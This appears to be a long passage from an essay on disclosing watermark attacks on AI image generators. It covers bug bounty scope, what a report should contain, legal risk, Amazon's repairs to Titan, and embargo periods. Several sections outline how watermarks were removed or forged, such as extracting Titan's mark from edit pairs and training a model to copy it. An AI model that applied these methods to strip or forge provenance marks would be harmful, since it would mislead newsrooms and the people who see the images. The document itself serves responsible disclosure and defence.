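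In their ethics statement, the researchers describe a "no-harm" principle. They used open-source versions of the watermarks on their own hardware, with public data, and never queried a commercial service. They don't mention notifying anyone, and they promise to release their code once a journal or conference accepts the paper.

There is a sensible argument for working this way, since no company's product was under attack and designers who publish a scheme with its code expect other academics to try to break it. Someone could also object that notifying every company that might conceivably be affected would overwhelm security teams with papers they could read for themselves.

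But the precautions protect companies only from the experiment, and publication could still expose them to the attack. In the paper's scenario, a customer of a company that sells access to an image generator wants unmarked pictures. The attack needs neither the company's detector nor any knowledge of its watermark, so an attacker could try it on a commercial generator as soon as the code appears. Chen and colleagues did not test live services, so they could not know whether it would work there. The companies could have found out privately in an afternoon if they had received a short message with the draft paper. Such a message makes no claim about the company's own product, so it suits the team that designed the watermark better than a bug bounty.

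Publishing without first notifying developers is easiest to defend when the researcher has nothing confidential to tell them, as with a mathematical limit on all watermarks or a test showing that a detector fails on cropped pictures. It is harder to defend when an attack comes with working code, even if the researcher tried it only on academic schemes.

### Where companies accept reports

Google and OpenAI both run bug bounties, programmes that pay outsiders for reports of certain flaws. Neither company mentions watermarks in announcing its AI programme, so a researcher has to argue from the nearest wording that an attack is covered.

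The Google wording that comes closest to covering watermark attacks is in an older set of rules, the *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*. An AI report qualifies if an attacker can "reliably trigger a misclassification in a security control" and gain from it, but not if the misclassification creates no convincing route to harm. A removal or forgery attack triggers misclassification. It is less clear whether Google would call the SynthID detector a security control, because the detector informs people about pictures and does not guard an account or a computer.

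In October 2025 Google moved AI issues from its abuse programme to a separate AI Vulnerability Reward Program. *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) announced the change and asked people to report worrying content through the feedback buttons inside each product, which record the model version and other context. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, the new programme covers attacks that change a victim's account, leak private information, steal a model's parameters or persistently disable a service, among others. None of these involves removing a watermark. Kotsovinos and Flynn present the change as a transfer of the old issues, so the clause about security controls may have carried over and is worth quoting.

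Google's treatment of jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its own rules, gives some idea of how its staff might see a removal attack. *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* explains that Google excluded jailbreaks because they usually affect only the attacker's own session, duplicates are hard to identify, and there may be infinitely many of them. Much of that applies to removing a watermark, since the attacker alters their own copy of a picture and there are countless ways to alter one. But a jailbreak may affect no one outside the chat, whereas someone who removes the mark from a fake flood picture does so to deceive the people who see it later.

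OpenAI (2026) accepts a broader range of reports. In March it opened a Safety Bug Bounty for abuse and safety problems that fall short of a security vulnerability. Staff can pass reports between this program and the existing security bounty. The listed topics are mostly AI agents, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, and the systems that protect accounts. The program excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI considers other flaws case by case if they have "direct paths to user harm and actionable, discrete remediation steps".

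Under that clause, a report about one faulty editing feature in ChatGPT would have a decent chance of being accepted. OpenAI could reject a report of an attack that works on every invisible watermark, even if it agreed with the findings, because there may be no discrete step it can take in response. OpenAI also accepts reports of ways to bypass its controls on automated use, which might include a way around the limits on its online image detector.

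Researchers should not read too much into a rejection. In the first year of Google's AI bounties, about one in six of more than 140 reports led product teams to make a change, roughly the same share as in its other programmes. A company can also accept watermark reports without mentioning them in its rules, and Amazon fixed a reported fault in Titan's watermark. If the bounty team closes a report, the researcher can send it to the engineers who published the watermark, since they are more likely to see why it matters.

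Google pays a bounty only if the researcher gives it time to fix the flaw before disclosing it. It does not ask for silence afterwards ("we buy bugs, not silence"), and it will comment on drafts. Researchers who don't want the money can also ask for comments.

### What the report should contain

Developers have to reproduce a flaw before they can do much about it, and with AI products they often can't. Google's bounty team says that even a well-written report with a clear screen recording is sometimes not enough, because related models behave differently, settings change, and a fault may appear only once in a hundred attempts. Staff then can't tell whether the report is wrong or they were unlucky.

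Watermark researchers can send the developer the images themselves. For each example, the developer needs the original file, the attacked file, the detector's results for both and the time of each check. The original proves that the image was watermarked before the attack, and the times matter because the developer may have changed the detector since.

The report also needs to give the attack's success rate and the number of recordings tested. Ma and colleagues succeeded on 27 of 30 recordings, or 90%, but with so few recordings the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 74% to 98%. Even 30 successes out of 30 would not prove that an attack always works, since one with a true success rate of 90% would do that well about 4% of the time.

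An attack with a low success rate can still be worth reporting. For one type of AI-agent attack, OpenAI wants the reported behaviour to occur at least half the time, which makes sense when an attacker gets one chance at a victim. But a forger can make several pictures of the same event and discard the failures. If each picture independently has a 20% chance of fooling the detector, there is about a 67% chance that at least one of five will succeed.

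In February 2026 the photojournalist Georg Berg told Google's AI bounty programme that Gemini had wrongly linked one of his photographs to Google's AI. Berg (2026) writes in *Novel Vulnerability Report* that he took the picture with a Canon camera and edited it in Adobe Lightroom without generative tools. The file carried a C2PA record of his edits, but Gemini still answered that most or all of the picture "was edited or generated with Google AI". He offered Google the camera's original file and suggested checking SynthID results against such records. By his account, the programme turned his proposal down.

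Berg's complaint deserves an answer, because working photographers have reason to fear a false alarm like this. But his evidence is one photograph. He calls the problem systemic and blames how the detector handles local adjustments to sharpness and exposure, an explanation he draws partly from his conversation with Gemini. A chatbot's explanation of a separate detector's result is not evidence of how that detector works. He also opens with the damage to journalism, while Google's rules call for a short report and a demonstration. Testing fifty photographs before and after the same adjustments would have shown whether the editing triggered the false alarms and how often.

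The report should say who else may be affected, including companies whose watermarks the researcher has not tested, and when the researcher plans to publish. If the researcher later finds an error, they should tell the developer. Müller and colleagues corrected their image-quality figures after finding a mistake in their data processing, and a developer working from the earlier version would have misjudged how visible the attack was.

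### An invented report

Suppose a researcher finds a removal attack on the pictures of an imaginary company, Tarnbrook, which runs an image generator and a public detector. The report could fit on a page:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Summary | Pictures from Tarnbrook Image 4 can escape Tarnbrook Check with little visible change |
| System and dates | Image 4, web version, standard settings; detector checked from 2 to 20 March |
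| Type of weakness | Removal. Probably not specific to Tarnbrook, because the attack also works on one academic scheme |
| What an attacker needs | One finished picture and a home computer; no access to the detector |
| Result | The detector recognised 118 of 120 new pictures. After the attack it missed 97 of those 118 (82%) |
| Comparison | After ordinary re-saving it missed 1 of the same 118. It flagged none of 120 camera photographs |
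| Visible damage | Volunteers picked out the attacked picture in 56 of 100 pairs; guessing would give about 50 |
| Who else | Two photo apps license the watermark (not tested). The academic scheme's designers receive a report today |
| Attached | 20 sets of files with the detector's answers; code on request, encrypted |
| Unknown | Whether the attack works on video or on pictures smaller than those tested |
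| Publication | Workshop talk on 14 July; draft to Tarnbrook by 15 June |
| Requests | A named contact, confirmation that the files reproduce the result, and corrections to the draft |

The comparison with re-saving is the easiest line to leave out, but Tarnbrook's engineers will look for it first. Without it, they could suspect that the detector fails on any file that has been through another program, which would need a different repair. The camera photographs also help rule out a faulty detector, since one that flags everything or nothing can't distinguish watermarked images from others. But 120 photographs are far too few to establish the detector's false alarm rate, which could be as high as about 2.5%. Tarnbrook will know that rate much more precisely than the researcher does.

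In the entry on weakness type, the researcher writes that the attack probably isn't specific to Tarnbrook. This warns the company not to expect a simple patch and makes it harder to dismiss the report as a complaint about one careless setting. The list of unknowns gives the engineers their first tests to run.

The researcher holds the code back until Tarnbrook asks for it, as Ma and colleagues did with their vendors. The example files let the engineers confirm the effect, and fewer copies of the code circulate in the meantime. Google's abuse rules include a public key for encrypting such material.

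### Legal risks for the researcher

The legal risk depends heavily on whether researchers test offline or on a live service. Chen and colleagues tested open-source schemes offline, so they weren't bound by a commercial provider's terms. A researcher who tests a live generator has usually agreed to terms of service, which may forbid automated queries or attempts to defeat safeguards. The most likely penalty for a breach is a closed account, though the company could also sue.

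The invented report needed 476 detector checks, which would take one person about 48 days at SynthID Detector's limit of around ten a day. Opening extra accounts would be quicker, but it would evade the limit. A researcher should ask for test access first and keep a written record of the answer.

U.S. copyright law also forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions every three years, and one already covers good-faith security research. In October 2024 the Librarian refused a further exemption for researchers who test generative AI for bias and other harmful output. The Copyright Office had advised that the obstacles those researchers described came mainly from companies' control over accounts and access, which an exemption would not change. A watermark researcher who only alters finished images may never bypass such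 a lock, but one who extracts a private detector from an app might.

Researchers would like a safe harbour, a written promise that the company will not sue or ban people who test in good faith and follow its rules. Google offers only part of this. Its policy on prohibited uses of generative AI has an exception for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic purposes, and its bounty team says that this lets journalists, academics and security researchers report vulnerabilities through the product feedback buttons. Under the bounty rules, testers may target only their own accounts and must not disrupt the service or break any law.

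An exception to a usage policy protects a researcher less than a promise not to sue, and Google can offer either one only on its own behalf. When an attack affects several companies' images, the researcher needs to read each company's terms before testing. Bounty rules may also require researchers to follow other companies' terms, as OpenAI's do for tests of connections between its agents and outside tools.

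## What a developer can repair after a report

Telling a developer early gives it time, which helps only if it can change something. The best documented case is Amazon's repair of Titan, an image generator that its cloud-computing division, AWS, offered through Bedrock, a service for renting AI models.

### Amazon's first repair of Titan

Titan put an invisible watermark in every picture it made. In April 2024, AWS opened a detector to customers and suggested it to news organisations and fraud-detection teams, among others (AWS, 2024). A customer uploaded a picture and learned whether it had a Titan watermark and, if it did, whether the confidence was low, medium or high.

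AWS's launch of a programme for receiving vulnerability reports prompted HiddenLayer, an AI security company, to examine Titan. Wickens and Schulz (2024), in *Attack on AWS Bedrock's 'Titan'*, traced the weakness they found to Titan's image editing. When customers uploaded their own photograph and had Titan change one small part, Titan spread its watermark over the whole photograph. The customer then had two versions that differed, over most of their area, only by the watermark. The researchers used these matched pairs to separate the watermark from the picture.

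The researchers could put Titan's watermark on a real photograph without visibly changing it, and Amazon's detector reported the watermark with high confidence. They could also remove it. The detector had recognised a Titan picture of a dog and a bee with high confidence, but it found no watermark after the attack. The researchers attacked Titan's first version, but the second had the same weakness. They showed single examples and gave no success rates.

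The mark followed the outlines of objects, so a mark from one picture usually failed on another unless the second picture had few edges or edges similar to the first's. This protected real photographs very little, because an attacker could upload the photograph they wanted to discredit.

HiddenLayer reported the problem through the new programme. On 13 September 2024 AWS changed the code so that Titan marked only the areas it had altered. This removed the cause of the problem, because there was no longer a mark to extract outside the edited area, and the customer had no unmarked copy of the new content inside it to compare. Customers did not have to do anything. HiddenLayer published its findings on 17 October, 34 days after the repair, with a statement in which AWS thanked the company for "responsibly disclosing this issue".

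Wickens and Schulz praise AWS's quick reaction but do not say when they sent the report, so the full length of the embargo is unknown. They also write that AWS has fixed everything they found, but they do not describe testing the repaired service.

The repair probably also made the watermark more accurate. Suppose a resident photographs a flood and uses Titan to remove a litter bin from the foreground. Before September 2024, the whole picture would have carried the mark, and a crop showing only the water could have been identified as Titan's work. After the change, only the spot where the bin stood would carry it. A detector that showed which part carried the mark would help readers most, but Titan's gave one answer for the whole picture. Gowal and colleagues list partly AI-made pictures among the problems SynthID's developers still need to work on.

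### Whether the repair held

Dong, Shuai and colleagues (2025) at Zhejiang University in China later forged Titan's watermark without the editing feature. In *WMCopier*, they trained a generative model on 5,000 pictures generated by Titan, and it learned the watermark's pattern well enough to reproduce it on other images. They needed neither the detector nor any knowledge of how the watermark worked.

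Dong and colleagues forged the mark on four sets of 100 images. Three sets were photographs, and one came from a different AI generator. Amazon's detector accepted every forgery in three of the sets and 99 in the fourth, nearly always with high confidence. An older method that also relied on finished pictures succeeded only 28% to 42% of the time, so the detector was at least not flagging everything. The forgeries differed little from the originals on a standard pixel measure, but the team reports no test with human viewers, and Google's team found that such measures are a poor guide to what people notice.

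Dong and colleagues do not say when they ran these tests or which version of Titan they used. They must have run them between April 2024, when the detector opened, and March 2025, when Amazon responded, so the tests could have come before or after the September repair. The repair could not have stopped the attack in either case, because it changed where Titan put the mark in edited pictures, and Dong and colleagues collected pictures that Titan had generated from scratch, which carry the mark throughout. Their result shows a second weakness and is not evidence of whether AWS had properly fixed the first.

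The team reported the attack to Amazon's responsible AI staff and worked with them on a defence. On 28 March 2025, about six and a half months after the first repair, Amazon released an update for Titan and its newer generator, Nova Canvas. Amazon said the update improved "watermark detection robustness" without reducing accuracy. Dong and colleagues do not report retesting their forgeries after the update, so it is unclear whether it stopped them. A later attack called WRATH also targeted Amazon's mark.

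Amazon would have had some trouble finding a complete fix, because other watermarks had the same weakness. Dong and colleagues also forged four published watermarks, and the detectors accepted between 86% and 100% of the forgeries. Those detectors used a lenient cut-off that would wrongly identify 5% of unmarked pictures as watermarked.

### Changes to the detector

Amazon did not explain what it changed in March 2025. Google's researchers have described their options in more detail. They stress that a developer can update the detector at any time and the new version will also work better on old pictures, whereas a new encoder improves only the pictures that people generate from then on.

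A developer can respond to a report by training the system on the attack. Google's team has made sure that SynthID survives some simple attacks that redraw a picture with another AI model. The team also tries to break SynthID and adds the relevant attacks it finds to its automated tests. A developer could use a researcher's sample images in the same way. But it is hard to make a watermark resist many kinds of attack at once, and the developer may have to accept worse performance elsewhere or a more visible mark.

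Adjusting the detector's cut-off is quicker than retraining it. Google's approach relies on a stored collection of marked and unmarked pictures, which staff can update without retraining. They can also let the detector answer "unsure". This is better than a confident yes or no when, for example, a picture seems to match several payloads at once, because someone has probably tampered with it.

Dong and colleagues looked for a test to tell forged marks from genuine ones and found that forged marks were more fragile. After mild blurring, the detector for Stable Signature still read 87% of the bits in genuine marks, but only 65% to 68% in forged ones. However, genuine pictures that had already suffered slight damage, as most pictures online have, could not be told apart from forgeries. A developer that rejected every fragile mark would therefore also reject many real ones.

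Limiting access to the detector would not have stopped the attack by Dong and colleagues, who used Amazon's detector only to measure their success. Such limits can also discourage useful research. The group chose Amazon's watermark because Google did not then let the public use its detector, so they could not have told whether a forgery of Google's watermark had worked. A developer with a private detector may therefore receive fewer reports than its watermark's flaws warrant.

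A developer can also guard against forgery by keeping records of what its generator has made. Google's team explored storing a fingerprint, a compact numerical description, of each picture. The detector would then accept a mark only if the picture also resembled one in the database. A camera photograph with a forged mark would normally fail this check, even if the forgery was perfect. But storage costs money, and accidental matches become more likely as the database grows. Google's team therefore expects developers to delete fingerprints after a time, so the check cannot help with older pictures.

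### Changes to the encoder

A better detector can do little about weaknesses in the mark itself. Google's team tries to tie each mark to the content of its picture, and penalises SynthID during training if a mark would still work after someone moved it to another picture. Tying marks to content is not a complete defence, because Dong and colleagues' model learned to produce Titan's mark on new images even though that mark already followed the outlines of objects.

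The randomness in a watermark has to meet two competing requirements. If a user repeats a request with the same prompt and random starting point, the generator should return an identical marked picture. Otherwise, an attacker could compare the copies and see how the mark varies. But pictures that are similar and not identical should carry clearly different marks, so that someone who can guess what a simple picture will look like cannot also guess its mark. Neither requirement is easy to meet for nearly blank pictures, so the developer may do better to leave them unmarked.

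Dong and colleagues tested a related defence in which the encoder picks each payload at random from a pool. With 100 payloads in the pool, forgeries passed 73% to 78% of the time when the attack learned from 5,000 pictures. With 20,000 pictures, the rate went back up to between 93% and 96%. These tests also used the lenient 5% cut-off. The forgeries in the 20,000-picture test matched only about 72% of the payload's bits on average, so a stricter detector would probably have rejected many more.

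They also tried their attack on the semantic watermark Tree-Ring. It failed, since the detector accepted forgeries no more often than it would mistakenly accept unmarked pictures. They recommend semantic watermarks as a promising defence. But Müller and colleagues had already forged Tree-Ring by another method, so a developer that switched to it because of this report would have become vulnerable to that method.

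A watermark's design affects how easily its developer can replace the encoder. SynthID adds its mark after the generator has finished the picture, so Google can change the watermark without changing the generator. A company that builds the mark into its generator must alter the generator too, and may need a separate detector for each version.

A new encoder also needs extensive testing before release. During development, Google's staff compare marked and unmarked pictures side by side, aiming for a watermark so faint that they do little better than chance at telling them apart. To compare one version of SynthID with other watermarks, the team collected 10,000 ratings of each from outside viewers, then measured how well the marks survived 30 kinds of alteration on 10,000 photographs. Adjusting the detector's cut-off takes much less time than repeating these tests, so a report about the encoder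 warrants a longer wait before publication than one about the detector.

### How much a repair has to achieve

Google aims to make attacks by people without inside access too costly at scale. That goal is sensible given the impossibility results, but it doesn't specify how much an attack should cost.

Dong and colleagues estimate that generating 20,000 pictures costs about $800, or four cents each. At that price the 5,000 Titan pictures would have cost around $200, and the pool of payloads raised the cost roughly fourfold. The extra $600 might put off a prankster, but it is trivial for a government or a political campaign. The attacker also pays it only once. After the model has learned the mark, each further forgery costs very little, so the extra expense matters little to someone who wants thousands of them.

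A defence that makes the attacker do more work for every picture is more useful against attacks at scale. Query limits do this if the attacker needs the detector's answers for each image. Fingerprints may do it too, because a forger would have to make each picture resemble something in the developer's database. Changing the encoder regularly would make the forger collect new pictures and start again, but only if the detector stops accepting the old marks. Dong and colleagues assume that the developer does not change the encoder during their attack.

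### What repairs cannot reach

The developer usually has to keep accepting watermarks from older versions. If Google's detector stopped reading an old version of SynthID, every picture with that version's mark would appear not to have been made by Google's AI. Google cannot recall those pictures and mark them again. A removal attack that works on an old encoder will keep working on those pictures unless an improved detector can find what is left of the mark.

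Forgers can also reuse old marks. AWS's first repair changed where Titan put its marks but, as far as AWS's statement shows, not the marks themselves. Someone who extracted a mark in August 2024 could therefore probably still have used it in October. Photographs that already carried forged marks would also still have tested as Titan's work.

Gowal and colleagues note that a detector may have to read several versions of a watermark at once, which takes more computing power, complicates its decisions and can carry a weakness from one version into the next. A developer could limit the damage by storing a version number in the payload and showing it to users. If a photograph of a 2026 flood carried a mark that the developer stopped using in 2024, a picture editor would have good reason to doubt the mark.

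A developer may still have to read old watermarks after shutting down the generator that made them. According to AWS's *Model lifecycle*, Titan's second version became a "legacy" model in December 2025 and was due to close on 30 June 2026. Barking Iguana's *Proving Where AI Content Came From*, a guide for software developers, confirms that it did. Nova Canvas closed on 30 September, according to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*. Amazon now has no reason to improve either model's watermark encoder, but people still have the images those models made.

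It is unclear whether outsiders can still check those pictures. *Amazon Titan Image Generator G1 model*, a page of AWS's user guide, describes a detector that reads marks from both generators and is still in public preview more than two years after it opened. But according to Barking Iguana's guide, AWS's documentation no longer explains how to run a detector. If AWS withdraws the detector, the marks will remain in the pictures but the public will be unable to read them.

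Open models are even harder to repair. A developer that has published its encoder or detector can release a better version but cannot delete the old one from other people's computers. For published models, Gowal and colleagues treat forgery as a more important threat than removal, and suggest payloads that depend on a private key, which the developer does not publish. They also warn that attackers can practise on a published model before attacking a private one from the same family.

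### How a software patch differs

HiddenLayer was also among those who reported a more conventional flaw to AWS, in the programming assistants Amazon Q Developer and Kiro. In its notice, AWS (2025) listed the affected versions and told users to upgrade. Upgrading protected users, but those who delayed remained exposed to attackers, who could now use the notice to find the flaw. Titan's repair avoided this problem because AWS changed the service on its own computers, so all customers got the repair at once.

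A repair of this kind is harder for outsiders to confirm. If a company publishes numbered versions of a program, a researcher can install the old and new ones and try the attack on both. AWS gave a date and a short description for each Titan update, but no version that anyone could go back to. Now that the generator has closed, nobody outside Amazon can repeat HiddenLayer's test on it.

Software patches do not undo everything either. AWS (2026) fixed a flaw in a security tool that stored files under a name outsiders could predict and register first. It warned that upgrading would not recover a name somebody had already taken, and asked people who had modified the code to patch their own copies. Watermark developers likewise cannot take back marks that attackers have already extracted or repair other people's copies of open models. Pictures made before the fix also keep the old watermark,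 and a popular generator makes millions more while the developer works on the repair.

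## How long to wait before publishing

An embargo needs an end date. It should give the developer time to make repairs, but while it lasts, people go on trusting a detector whose weakness other attackers may find for themselves. Software security specialists mostly use embargoes of 30 to 90 days. Researchers who attack AI systems have adopted these periods, although some of the reasons for them don't apply to watermarks.

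### The 45-day and 90-day rules

CERT/CC (2000) announced that from 9 October 2000 it would publish the flaws people reported to it 45 days after the first report, whether or not the vendor had a patch. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still contains that sentence. The staff consider 45 days a tough deadline for a large organisation and doubt that a shorter one would help. But they won't wait indefinitely for a patch, because people who find flaws often publish them on their own.

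CERT/CC publishes sooner if a threat is especially serious or attackers are already using the flaw, and later if the repair requires changing a standard or a core part of an operating system. In its advice to vendors, CERT/CC counts the 45 days from its first attempt to contact the vendor, so a vendor gains no time by ignoring the email.

The 90-day deadline is best known from Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software. Its researchers had spent more than a decade letting vendors choose the publication date, but many fixes took over six months and some vendors never fixed the flaw (Project Zero, 2019). Vendors did much better after the team introduced the deadline, though they may have had other reasons to speed up. By July 2025, the team had published only 95 of 2,131 flaws (4.5%) without a patch available.

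Project Zero has adjusted its 90-day deadline several times. From February 2015, a vendor whose fix was nearly ready could get 14 extra days. Under the 2021 "90+30" policy, if a vendor released a fix within the 90 days, Project Zero waited 30 days after the fix to publish the details, so that users could install it. For example, if the fix came out on day 47, the details came out on day 77.

In July 2025, Project Zero announced a trial of early notices (Willis, 2025). Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it would publish the vendor, the product, the report date and the deadline, but no technical details. The notices were meant for companies that build products from other companies' parts. A chip maker may have a fix ready for months before the phone makers that use its chips pass it on, and phone makers that see a notice know to ask for the fix. Project Zero was still updating its public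 list of these notices in November 2026.

On 13 November 2026 Project Zero replaced most of its earlier policy with a flat rule. It now publishes 90 days after the report, whether or not the vendor has released a fix (Silvanovich, 2026, *Policy and Disclosure*). The period falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. The new rule has no 14-day grace period or extra month after a patch. The team will publish earlier if the vendor asks or if somebody else has already made the details public. It may still grant a rare exception, as it did for the Spectre and Meltdown processor flaws, which it kept private for 216 days. Google's separate company-wide policy still sets 90 days and allows up to 14 more for a patch that the vendor has scheduled.

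### Why the periods are getting shorter

An embargo protects people only while attackers don't know about the flaw. Silvanovich argues that AI has made such secrecy less likely, because several people may now find the same bug within weeks of each other. Attackers can also use AI to work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so she thinks the extra month gave users a false sense of secrecy. Her team now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, and it no longer has time to negotiate over each one.

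Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced a similar change for flaws Anthropic reports to others. From 1 January 2027, its disclosure period will fall from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. Anthropic says it too sees more cases of people independently finding the same flaw. It will agree to a longer timetable when a fix requires changing a technical specification. Unlike Project Zero, Anthropic still sees value in waiting after a patch, and will withhold full technical details for 30 days.

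The shorter periods have critics. In ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins predicts that software maintainers will "burn out and give up". Vendors told Project Zero that a strict deadline could lead them to fix a minor bug before a worse one that had no deadline, and that a company facing an impossible deadline might stop trying to meet it. Silvanovich cites these worries as reasons to shorten the period in stages.

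As of 3 November, Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page listed 57 closed reports for 2026. Vendors fixed 19 of them within 30 days and 36 within 60 days. Six more reports had passed their deadline without a fix, and five of those concerned Google's own Pixel phones or Android. Ninety days is therefore not generous even for a large company with an experienced security team, and most of these reports concerned ordinary software bugs that could be fixed without retraining a model.

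### Which reasons apply to watermarks

At the time, Project Zero allowed 30 days after a patch for users to install it. Users don't need that time when a company repairs its own service, as AWS did with Titan. Wickens and Schulz nevertheless waited 34 days after that repair, and they don't explain why. A shorter wait would probably have done little harm, and a week or two would have been enough to repeat the attack on the repaired service. A longer wait makes sense if other companies license the watermark and have to update their own systems.

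Project Zero's defence of publishing unfixed flaws also fits watermarks poorly, because a watermark attack often works on its own. Project Zero argues that one of its reports usually describes only one flaw in a chain, so an attacker would need to do a lot more work to turn it into a real attack, and anyone able to do that work could manage without the report. But someone with working code for a watermark removal attack can use it on a fake news photograph the same day. This is a reason to take the embargo seriously when a repair is possible, and to think about what to publish as well as when.

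The argument about independent discovery does apply here, though its strength depends on how easy the weakness is to notice. Any Titan customer who compared an edited photograph with the original could have noticed that the watermark covered the whole picture. A researcher who finds something that easy to notice should assume that others will too, and should keep the embargo short. Silvanovich makes the related point that a flaw's severity affects how much harm it could do, but not how likely attackers are to find it.

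Project Zero also publishes the details of a flaw immediately if the vendor declines to fix it, reasoning that the vendor has in effect said it is not a security bug. Bounty programmes may well reject reports of watermark attacks as out of scope, and a researcher could then apply the same rule. That would be hasty if only the bounty staff had seen the report. Once the engineers who maintain the watermark have also declined to act, there is little reason to wait.

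The early notices could be useful for SynthID, since OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao depend on a watermark that Google maintains. A notice that somebody had reported a way to remove SynthID from pictures would prompt these companies to ask Google about it. It would give attackers almost no new information, because Google already says that heavy alteration can defeat detection. A notice about a forgery attack needs more thought. Knowing that the detector might be wrong would help people accused of faking a photograph, but it would also help people who want to dismiss genuine detections.

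### Flaws that attackers are already using

Google's policy shortens the period to seven days when attackers are already using an unpatched flaw, because each further day of secrecy lets them compromise more devices or accounts. Google accepts that a week may be too short for a patch, but it expects the vendor at least to publish advice, such as temporarily turning off a service. If the vendor has published neither by then, Google supports researchers who release details. Anthropic also uses seven days.

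The same reasoning suits watermarks, since a company can tell newsrooms within a week that a missing mark proves nothing. But it is hard to know when the rule applies. A successful removal leaves nothing for the detector to find, so the company may never learn that the attack is in use. Forgery is easier to notice, because a photographer with the camera's original file can challenge the result. The best available evidence that a removal attack is in use may be a working tool that anyone can download. If a researcher finds that such a tool exploits the same weakness, an embargo of several months protects almost nobody.

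### How machine-learning researchers adopted the deadlines

Researchers began applying the 90-day period to language models in 2023. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, several at Google DeepMind, found that a simple prompt could make ChatGPT reproduce passages of its training data word for word. They told OpenAI on 30 August 2023 and published on 28 November, 90 days later. They warned that blocking the prompt would not fix the underlying problem, because the model would still have memorised the text.

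*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, which Carlini published with another group in March 2024, was easier to act on. The researchers recovered one layer of some OpenAI models through the company's API, with OpenAI's permission. They told every company they knew to be vulnerable. By the time the paper came out, OpenAI and Google had changed their APIs to make the attack harder.

Both embargoes date from a time when three months of secrecy seemed normal. They are still instructive because the companies could do much more about one attack than the other. The model-stealing attack relied on information that the interface gave out, which the companies could restrict. The extraction attack revealed something about how the model had learned, which OpenAI could not change without a new model. Titan's editing fault resembles the model-stealing case, while an attack that works on every watermark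 resembles the extraction case.

### What counts as publication

A promise to tell the developer "before publication" is vague because a research paper becomes public in stages. The researcher submits it to a conference, may post a preprint, sends in a final version and gives a talk, and these steps can be more than a year apart.

Security conferences keep submissions confidential, so submitting a paper to one doesn't end an embargo. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, posts anonymous submissions publicly during review, so the embargo on an attack has to end before the paper is submitted there.

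Disclosure before publication means disclosure before the preprint, which is usually the first version that outsiders can read. UnMarker, a removal attack by Kassis and Hengartner, appeared as a preprint in May 2024 and at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2025. A developer told just before the conference talk would have learned of the attack a year after it became public.

**Before the final version.** The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy asks for final copies within a month of acceptance and puts them online immediately. A paper for its May 2027 meeting can therefore be public many months earlier.

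Disclosing the attack before the talk rather than before the paper gives the developer the least protection, because the paper has usually been public for some time by then. It makes sense only when the researcher presents the work without releasing a paper first.

Researchers who promise a company an embargo should promise it only until the method first becomes public, which for most papers is when the preprint is posted.

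Conferences differ in how far their rules address timing. For several years, the IEEE symposium's calls for papers have described disclosure 45 to 90 days before publication as consistent with researchers' ethical obligations, citing CERT/CC and Project Zero. They have reserved longer periods for exceptional cases and have not required authors to tell the vendor before submitting. USENIX Security, another leading security conference, focuses on researchers' reasoning. According to *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025), its 2026 call requires every submission to include an ethics analysis based on stakeholders, the people and organisations that the research could affect. For a watermark attack, these would include the developer, newsrooms that use the detector, and people who might be falsely accused of faking a picture. NeurIPS and ICLR have relied on general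 codes of ethics, under which authors are asked to consider harm but not to wait a set number of days.

Reviewers at these conferences are not supposed to know who wrote a paper, but a report to a company needs a name and an email address. The company may then thank the researchers publicly, as AWS thanked HiddenLayer. If it does so during review, anyone who recognises the attack will know who wrote the paper. Researchers can ask the company to delay its thanks until the conference has decided, and say in the submission that they told "the affected company" on a given date. A preprint that names the authors can also reveal who they are to reviewers, so researchers should check whether the conference allows one during review.

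Reviewers may also work for the developer. A Google employee who reviews an attack on SynthID has to keep the paper confidential, even from colleagues, so researchers shouldn't assume that submitting a paper notifies the developer.

Tying the embargo to the paper's acceptance is also risky. If reviewers reject the paper, the researchers will probably submit it elsewhere. A company that expected to read about the flaw in August may then wait another year, and someone else may publish it in the meantime. Agreeing on a calendar date in the first report avoids this.

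### The dates in the watermark cases

In *MARKNULL* (August 2026), Cao, Li and colleagues describe a removal attack that defeated SynthID on all 20 pictures they tested. They write that they "will disclose" the findings to Google's security team, although their code, trained models and test samples were already public. They also thank a shepherd, a reviewer who oversees the last corrections before a conference publishes a paper, so the promise was still in the future tense after review. They may have written to Google in the meantime and forgotten to update the sentence, but the paper gives no disclosure date that would settle it.

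Jiang, Hu and colleagues, who attacked Amazon's watermark in *WRATH*, notified the company before writing their ethics statement, but they don't give the date. They gave Amazon enough detail to support a repair. The table lists these cases with the others whose dates are at least partly public.

| Case | Developer told | Repair | Paper public | What the dates leave open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titan, editing fault (Wickens and Schulz) | Before 13 September 2024 | 13 September 2024 | 17 October 2024, 34 days after the repair | How long AWS had the report |
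| Titan, forgery learned from finished pictures (Dong and colleagues) | Before 28 March 2025 | Update on 28 March 2025 | 2025 | How long Amazon had the report, and whether the update stopped the attack |
| Titan and six academic schemes, *WRATH* (Jiang and colleagues) | Before the paper | None reported | Undated | Every date |
| SynthID pictures, *MARKNULL* (Cao and colleagues) | The paper promises a report to Google | None reported | August 2026, with code | Whether Google heard before the public did |
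| SynthID speech and two other companies' marks, *ScrambleMark* (Ma and colleagues) | Before release | None reported | 2026, for a conference in May 2027 | How long the three companies had |

No case in the table gives both the date of the report and the date of the repair, so the public evidence doesn't show whether 30, 45 or 90 days suits a watermark repair. The 34 days for Titan, often the only figure available, are how long HiddenLayer waited after the repair, not how long the repair took. Ma and colleagues give no dates. Listing the dates of the report, reply and repair in each paper's ethics statement would take one line and would eventually let others set a waiting period based on evidence.

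### Two invented calendars

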